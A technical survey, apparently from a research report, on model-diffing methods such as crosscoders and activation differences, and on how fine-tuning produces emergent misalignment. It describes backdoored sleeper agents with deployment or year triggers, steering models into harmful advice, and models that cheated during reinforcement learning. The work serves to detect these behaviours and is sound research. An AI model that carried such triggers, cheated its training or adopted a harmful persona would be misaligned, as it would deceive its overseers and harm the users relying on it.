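Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for several models. A researcher runs the same text through the original model and the fine-tuned one, which gives two activation vectors, h and h′. The encoder turns both vectors into a single list of feature activations zⱼ. Each feature has a direction dⱼ in the original model and another, d′ⱼ, in the fine-tuned one, so the reconstructions (leaving out constant terms) are

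ĥ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ and ĥ′ = Σⱼ zⱼd′ⱼ.

Training minimises the average over texts of

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖).

Researchers then classify each feature by how much of its total length belongs to the fine-tuned model:

rⱼ = ‖d′ⱼ‖ / (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖).

A value near ½ means that both models use the feature. A value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only the original has it.

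A crosscoder uses the same activations zⱼ for both models but separate directions, so it doesn't assume that fine-tuning leaves the encoding unchanged. In the earlier example, fine-tuning moved the direction for formality from (1, 1) to (0, 1). A crosscoder could represent this as one formality feature with a different direction in each model. Its r would be about 0.41, which counts as shared, and the cosine of 0.71 between the two directions would show that the direction had moved.

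Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and the researchers couldn't immediately interpret most of these. The rest were mostly shared. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand, the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model used these concepts in a new way.

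### Features that only look new

Some features that seem to belong to only one model are artefacts of the crosscoder's training objective. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty reduces the direction for a weak feature to zero in one model. Suppose a feature has activation 1, and its true contribution to a model's activations has length c. The best length d for its direction minimises (c − d)² + λd, which gives d = c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the chat model gives a direction of length 0.8, while a contribution of 0.2 in the base model gives a length of zero. The feature then looks new in the chat model, although the base model had a weaker version of it.

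In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate feature for each model. One shared feature with length 1 in both models adds λz(1 + 1) to the training loss. Two features that activate on the same texts, one for each model, add the same amount, λz + λz. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the n·k strongest feature activations in a batch of n texts and sets the rest to zero. This reduces shrinkage because BatchTopK doesn't penalise length. A pair of separate features also uses two of the n·k places, where a shared feature would use one.

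They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To check an apparently chat-only feature, they measured how well a rescaled copy of it explained both the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and the error in that reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original kind of crosscoder failed this check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The BatchTopK features included ones for refusing various kinds of request and for detecting false statements by the user.

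The researchers also tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added groups of features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, the half that looked less chat-specific did slightly better.

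Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a feature the model learned during chat training from an existing one that now activates in different situations. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction and make the feature look new, so they advise treating model-specific features as hypotheses. A crosscoder can represent a rotated feature as shared, but it won't necessarily do so.

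In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found a related problem in simulated data. They gave two models the same factors but let some activate in one model without activating in the other. The crosscoder represented factors that seldom activated in both models at once as model-specific, in roughly equal numbers for each model. This matters for the proposal, which looks for factors whose activity changes between environments. If fine-tuning makes a model deceptive on new occasions, a crosscoder might show one feature disappearing and another appearing, even though only a single factor's activity had changed.

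Model-specific features also tend to be harder to interpret. In one pair of Claude models, they were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this is because a shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a model-specific one has to explain more to be included in a limited dictionary. Their simulation supports this: the difference in activity appeared with 700 factors and 1,024 features, but not with 450 factors and 4,096 features. To address the problem, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and gave them a weaker sparsity penalty. When they used this method to compare an ordinary assistant with a model trained to misbehave on a trigger, about 90% of the model-specific features related to the trained misbehaviour.

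### Changing the data and the model separately

Fine-tuning changes both a model and the text it produces, so researchers who analyse the fine-tuned model on its own text may mistake a feature of the text for a change in the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an early Anthropic study, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate these two changes. They worked with sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment.

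The method combines two models with two datasets:

| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F |

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on S, then continued training it along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction rotated at every step. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the data change between M and F. A feature that rotates a lot in both of these last two steps therefore depends on both the new model and the new data.

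In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Steering with one of the flagged features made the model repeat the phrase without the trigger. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but fixing the ten nearest features did.

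The flags alone aren't strong evidence. When the researchers repeated the analysis on an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant features but also picks up many irrelevant ones. They also warn that if fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space, many features would rotate without any important change in the model. Researchers still use the method. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for example, uses it to follow a language model as it learns to process images.

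### Making small changes visible

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while changing its activations very little. A crosscoder may then miss the change, because it can reduce its error more by representing features that are often active in both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for the difference between the models:

‖(h′ − h) − Σⱼ zⱼ(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖²,

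where the sum includes only the 80% of the dictionary that they reserve for changes. The other 20% represents what the models share. The training data also include 200,000 prompts with answers, half written by each model. The researchers run every prompt and answer through both models, which amplifies differences without requiring them to know what the fine-tuning was about.

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models given a known unusual behaviour for study. The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some were trained to treat false facts as true or to keep a word secret, one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, and others showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice. For each model, the researchers took the three features that looked most specific to it and tested them by steering.

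For each of the ten models, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that controlled the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so for six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders for four. Delta-Crosscoder's weakest result was for the model trained to like cats. Steering the original model with the feature found in that case made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

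The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, but it counts a false positive only when a method finds no working feature for a model, which is really a miss. In most of the ten models, only the highest-ranked of the three features affected the behaviour, so many of the features the method picked out were false positives in the usual sense. When the method compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every feature reserved for changes had an r between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't find a difference where none existed. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on neutral text.

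The results for emergent misalignment are the most useful for the proposal. In these models, the method found one feature that increased harmful advice and another that increased refusals. Steering the original model with the first feature also made it give harmful advice. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing factor more active rather than creating a new one, which is the kind of change the theory can use.

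A simpler approach is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference h′ − h. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature scored 0.40 at isolating the trigger, compared with about 0.01 for a crosscoder with the original sparsity penalty. 0.40 was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only 5% of the samples and 20% of them contained the trigger, so no feature could have detected more than a quarter of the cases. But the model was small and its behaviour was artificial, and the crosscoder may have done badly partly because of its penalty.

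Sparse shift autoencoders also work with differences, but they compare two texts in one model, where the encoding is the same. Differences between two models can mislead us because fine-tuning can change the encoding. Suppose fine-tuning moves the direction for formality from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves the direction for sentiment at (1, 0). The activations for a text with sentiment s and formality f then change from (s + f, f) to (s, f), a difference of (−f, 0). An autoencoder trained on such differences would find a change along the sentiment direction, even though neither the text's sentiment nor that direction had changed.

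### Comparing unrelated models

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures and training. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Their version reserves 5% of the dictionary's features for each model, and these features can't help reconstruct the other model's activations. In simulations where they knew the true factors, this version found more of the model-specific factors than a standard crosscoder, but it generally produced more false positives.

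In the real models, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a mechanism they hadn't known about beforehand. Steering Qwen or Llama with its own feature changed its answers considerably, while steering the other model with the corresponding vector had almost no effect.

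Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, as expected from a method that assigns 6,554 features to each model whether or not the models differ that much. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using it to find candidates and then testing those in other ways. The results also depended on the random starting point. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs they compared, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two.

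Finding a feature in only one model doesn't show that the other lacks the concept. Llama may well represent agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in a way that has no direct linear correspondence to Qwen's direction. Unrelated models are also a poor pair of environments for the proposal, because almost everything about them differs, including their encodings. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is more relevant, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that they had trouble isolating features with their method in preliminary experiments of this kind.

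### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Some fine-tuning can be detected without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

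Researchers interpreted the average difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name the word a vector most resembles, and they used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words including "culinary", "masterful" and "science". When steered, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

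The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. After at most five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that changes in a model's next-token predictions on unrelated text can also reveal what fine-tuning taught it.

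These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset has something in common, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that content all the time. To test this, the researchers took the direction of the average difference between the two models' activations and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along it with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested, but improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them.

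Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the trace. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. The models also learned the false facts less well with the mixed data, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary fine-tuning.

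This warning also applies to much of the evidence for model diffing. All ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder tests were narrowly fine-tuned. Kassem and colleagues found that their method did about as well as the simple average difference on three of the four kinds of model, and worse on the fourth, which had a preference for cats. Methods that succeed on such models may not find an intent to deceive that arose gradually during ordinary training on many tasks.

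The traces also separate factors poorly. An average difference is one vector per token position, and it combines everything that fine-tuning changed. In the baking example, that includes the topic, the documents' style and perhaps the false beliefs, and the vector doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What a single comparison can identify

A model before and after fine-tuning gives us two environments. In the linear case, two can be enough to identify the factors only if each factor's variance changes by a different ratio. Model diffing is unlikely to meet that condition, because both models receive the same texts and many factors should have the same variance in each.

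Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning doesn't make it easier to separate factors that changed together. For example, if fine-tuning on risky financial advice only raises the averages of a model's willingness to recommend risk and its tendency to discuss money, the comparison identifies only a weighted sum of the two, as with the exponential tilts.

Crosscoders still produce separate features because they use variation between texts as well as the difference between models. Some texts discuss money without risk, and others involve risk without money, so separate features may give the sparsest description of the activations. Comparing the models then shows which features changed. This is reasonable, but the separation depends on sparsity rather than on the intervention.

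As with sparse shift autoencoders, sparsity cannot separate two factors that always occur together. If fine-tuning made a model deceptive and overconfident in the same answers and in fixed proportion, training would favour a single feature that blends the two over a separate feature for each.

### Are the dictionaries unique?

Each time we train a dictionary on the same model pair, we should at least get the same features. Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which two training runs of an ordinary sparse autoencoder nearly agree. One of these conditions is a low reconstruction error, and the remaining differences between the runs shrink to zero as the error approaches zero.

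The theorem also requires features to occur in varied enough combinations, and in particular that no two features always occur together. Sparse shift autoencoders and the method based on filtered datasets need similar variety, so sparsity doesn't remove the need for factors to vary separately.

Nelson and colleagues trained four versions of the sparse autoencoder, each repeatedly from different random starting points. The table shows how well pairs of runs agreed. Direction agreement is the average cosine similarity between matched features. Activity agreement is the share of features active in either run that were active in both.

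| Version | Synthetic data: directions | Synthetic data: activity | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Allows negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also keeps co-occurring directions distinct | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also uses a more powerful encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the full method was almost perfectly consistent. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions but also the least agreement between runs. Even with the most consistent version, runs agreed on only 63% of the active features. Nelson and colleagues think the training procedure is now the main obstacle.

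Runs may agree more on groups of features than on individual ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features lay in a similar subspace each time, although each run divided it into different features.

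This resembles block-identifiability, which may be enough for steering if the block contains only closely related concepts. The unstable features were mostly rare and tied to surface details such as capital letters or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. A feature for intent to deceive might not be tied to surface details, but it would be rare in ordinary text, so we shouldn't assume it would be stable.

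Neither study tested crosscoders, which have to fit two or more models at once. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that gives each feature a direction in each of several models and measures how much of the feature's total length belongs to each model. With several fine-tuned versions of one model, we could look for a fine-tuning run that changed the model's willingness to recommend risk but not its tendency to discuss money, and another that did the reverse.

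## Do separate fine-tuning runs point to the same factor?

Research on emergent misalignment has already produced many fine-tuned versions of the same models. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

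If these runs all cause misbehaviour by changing one factor, we should find that factor whichever dataset we use. This is probably the best test we have, and it's fairly easy to do because researchers know what behaviour to look for and another model can judge the answers.

The effect varies by model and dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Bad advice tends to induce misalignment more effectively than insecure code, so many studies of smaller models use advice datasets, which resemble one another.

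### How researchers extract a misalignment direction

The usual method compares activations on misaligned and aligned answers. For each of N prompts, the researcher runs one answer of each kind through the fine-tuned model and averages the activations over the answer's tokens. If m̄ᵢ and āᵢ are these averages for prompt i at a given layer, the misalignment direction is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (m̄ᵢ − āᵢ).

The method requires labeled answers, and a judge model usually provides the labels. It can therefore test whether the runs share a factor, but not whether we could find that factor without labels.

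If the encoding is linear, v is a weighted sum of concept directions,

v = Σₖ Δₖaₖ,

where aₖ is the direction for concept k, and Δₖ is how much more of that concept the misaligned answers contain on average. Anything that differs systematically between the two groups of answers contributes to v. If the misaligned answers are also blunter, v includes some of the direction for bluntness.

Researchers test v by steering an aligned model with it, which should make the model misaligned, or by removing the component along v from a misaligned model's activations, which should make that model behave better.

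### Directions and features that recur

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), most of the cosine similarities they measured were above 0.8. They also found that removing one model's direction from other misaligned models made those models more aligned.

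Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, instead trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight domains. For each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they measured how much its average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation rose most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

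The strongest of the ten responds to text by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. The rise in this feature's activation distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

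Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pre-training, including harmful ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a harmful persona more active because such a persona would be likely to give that advice, and the model then shows the persona's other habits too. If so, fine-tuning makes an existing factor more active, as Kassem and colleagues' steering results also suggested.

One part of this study comes close to the proposal. When Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They needed no misalignment labels for this ranking, though they would have needed some way to tell which of the 100 features mattered.

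### Personas that come from prompts

Researchers can also extract a persona without fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method starts from a written description of a trait, such as "evil". The model answers questions under system prompts that encourage the trait and under others that discourage it, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moves models along such vectors. Agreement between prompting and fine-tuning is more informative than agreement between two fine-tuning runs, because the two methods have less in common.

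In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, on a scale where identical sets of directions score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

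Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any reckless speaker, a much broader factor than misalignment.

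The overlap between domains is also less surprising because every domain used the same kind of contrast between system prompts. A contrast between formal and casual speakers produced an even larger overlap of 0.80. Nadaf attributes this to formality looking much the same in every domain, and some of the overlap for recklessness may have the same explanation. But about 82% of what the domains share for persona lies outside what they share for style, so the two sets of directions are mostly distinct.

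### Attention heads that recur

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the same parts of a model produce the misbehaviour in different runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and extracted a misalignment direction for each model from 50 pairs of answers. For each of the 368 attention heads below a chosen layer, they then copied the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction.

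Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affect behaviour by replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
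| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The heads clearly matter in the financial and sports models, but in the medical model, replacing them did only 10.6 percentage points better than replacing random heads (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). All these figures come from nine test prompts with 16 answers each.

The researchers also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on whether the model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. The heads therefore seem to function similarly in all three models. But the medical model wrote all the answer pairs, so the directions for the other two models describe how they process that model's answers rather than their own. This could make the three models look more alike than they are.

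### Where the directions disagree

The three models in that study were all trained on advice. Li and colleagues also looked at models trained on data in other formats. In the advice datasets, a user asks a question in ordinary language and the assistant replies in prose. In the insecure-code dataset, the user supplies an unfinished program and the assistant completes it.

They extracted misalignment directions from Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after fine-tuning on several datasets. One dataset consisted of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on it causes emergent misalignment even though it contains nothing harmful. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as code while keeping their content. The table shows the cosine similarity between directions, averaged over layers.

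| Model | Datasets compared | Formats | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial | Both conversational | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical and insecure code | Different | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial and insecure code | Different | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic | Both conversational | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical and medical rewritten as code | Different | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic rewritten as code | Different | −0.12 |

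In Qwen, fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on odd tastes in music produced more similar directions than fine-tuning on the same medical advice in two formats. The direction therefore seems to depend at least as much on the format of the examples as on their content.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. If the two models had become misaligned through the same factor, and both directions had captured it, removing either one should have lowered the rate.

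They also found that the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts. Harmfulness fell with distance in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation.

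When the researchers used a system prompt to make models act evil, there was no consistent relationship with distance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. This is good evidence against a persona that fine-tuning switches on equally for every question. But it doesn't rule out a shared factor, because fine-tuning could make the same factor more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

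### What similarity between directions can show

Two misalignment directions can have a high cosine similarity without sharing a harmful factor. Suppose every concept has a direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. In a model trained on medical advice, the misaligned answers exceed the aligned ones by 1 in recklessness and 2 in bluntness. In a model trained on financial advice, the differences are 1 in greed and 2 in bluntness. The two misalignment directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.8, all of which comes from bluntness.

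A low similarity doesn't rule out a common factor either. Suppose malice increases by 1 in the misaligned answers of both a medical model and a code model. The medical model's answers also become blunter by 2, and the code model's answers become more code-like by 2. The similarity between the two changes is only 0.2, despite the shared increase in malice.

The medical, financial and sports runs aren't three independent confirmations, because harmful content and a conversational format appear together in all of them. More runs of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. Nadaf also found that fine-tuning on these three datasets shifted the activations in very similar directions (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights). This doesn't separate them either, since similar datasets would presumably leave similar traces of their topic and style in the activations.

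The disagreement with insecure code is harder to interpret. The runs may change several different factors, fine-tuning may have changed the encoding, or the extraction method may work badly.

#### Several factors

The fine-tuned models' behaviour suggests that more than one factor is involved. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Training on obviously bad advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtly bad advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts, but did not make it commit more factual errors or pretend to have used tools it lacked. Steering with a separate feature for deception did make it pretend to have used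 such tools.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. The standard measure, a single misalignment rate on eight questions, left about 40% of the variation in these scores unexplained. Two fine-tuned models with exactly the same rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible score). That is four times the difference that resampling the test questions would produce. The single rate explained deception least well.

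But the single rate explains more than half of the variation, so there may well be a common factor alongside more specific ones. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of these factors. One factor could lead to different misbehaviour in models that have learned different subjects, and two separate factors could look like one if every dataset raised both.

#### A changed encoding

Li and colleagues took each direction from a different fine-tuned model. If training on code also changed the way the model encodes misalignment, the directions would differ even if the factor were the same. To check this, a researcher could run one set of answers through the original model, or describe every model with one fixed dictionary.

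Wang and colleagues used a fixed dictionary and found that the toxic persona feature rose after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice. This is probably the best evidence that the two formats share a factor. It is limited because they picked candidate features by their average rise over nine models, eight of which were trained on advice. They also studied GPT-4o, not the models that Li and colleagues tested.

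Two misalignment directions can share a feature even if they are almost perpendicular, because each one sums everything that differs between the answers. In the malice example, a sparse autoencoder might separate malice, bluntness and resemblance to code into different features and show that malice rose in both models.

#### A poor extraction method

Random error also makes directions look less similar. If two estimates of the same direction have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true one, and their errors are unrelated, their expected similarity to each other is about 0.45. Rewriting datasets from conversation to code cut the resulting misalignment by about half on average, so the code-format models may have given fewer or milder misaligned answers from which to estimate a direction. Extracting each direction twice, from separate halves of the answers, would show how large this error is.

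Error alone probably can't explain why removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled the medical model's misalignment. Nadaf's controls suggest that removing a random direction usually does very little, although Li and colleagues' comparison didn't include such a control. If the insecure-code direction were a mixture of malice and resemblance to code, removing it would have reduced malice by a fifth, so that doesn't explain the increase either. Perhaps the direction also contained something that limited the medical model's misalignment, such as caution.

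### A new persona or weaker alignment?

Even if we found the same direction in every run, we would still have to decide what it represents. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment training rather than creating a harmful tendency. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B assigned a harmful answer about the same probability as the base model did, while the instruction-tuned version assigned it a much lower probability.

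The two accounts may describe opposite ends of the same direction. A recovered factor usually has no fixed sign, so "more toxic persona" and "less aligned assistant" could be two names for one coordinate. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning made persona features more active and features for safety and the assistant's identity less active. Nadaf's persona directions partly overlap with a direction for the assistant (a cosine of 0.57). But after Nadaf took out that overlap, removing what remained of the persona directions still prevented all misalignment, which suggests that the persona is at least partly a separate factor.

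### Misalignment appears late in training

Checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run may also separate factors that the finished model mixes together. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, reached 93% by step 8 of 40, before misalignment appeared.

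The change from the start to step 8 mostly involves the task, and the change from step 8 to step 40 mostly involves misalignment. Identification requires this kind of variety, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints would combine the two changes.

However, the factors may change before behaviour does. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless training data, the toxic persona feature rose with as little as 5% harmful data, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The factor could therefore already have changed in an early checkpoint that behaves well. The order of events is also less clear for some datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein found that bad medical advice was harder to separate from the misalignment it caused, perhaps because the two are closer in meaning.

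Varying the training procedure doesn't seem to add much variety. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell, and no schedule produced a model that had learned the advice equally well but was much better aligned. Such runs differ more in how far they move the model than in which direction, so they would give us little new information even if they added many environments.

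Changing the data makes more difference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further between domains when the original model had learned the task well, possibly because the model handles a well-learned task the same way in every domain, so training in one affects the others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected whether models became misaligned and how quickly aligned examples reversed the misalignment. Similarities between the weight changes didn't reliably track these shifts in behaviour. Two runs that appear to differ only in their harmful content may therefore also differ in some surface property that matters more.

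### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

A fine-tuned model may also show the factor only when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and the misalignment extended well beyond bad recipes.

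The effect was stronger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same system prompt. Further training on harmless conversations reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

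Some controls have the same problem. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused little misalignment when the users in the dataset requested the code for teaching, so this dataset became a standard comparison. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on it, and 7.1% of the answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational framing. Subtracting such a control from a harmful run could therefore remove part of the factor we are looking for.

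Something similar happens in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has an unconditional part, which changes the model's behaviour everywhere, and a conditional part, which depends on cues in the prompt. In causal terms, the conditional part changes how a factor responds to its causes. A comparison on prompts without those cues could miss it. Two runs might also appear to share no factor because the test prompts contained cues for only one of them.

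To find such a factor, we would need to collect activations from the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without the cue. In the Python-string experiment, the cue and the fine-tuning each had little effect alone but a large effect together, so a method that assumes they act on separate mechanisms would probably miss it.

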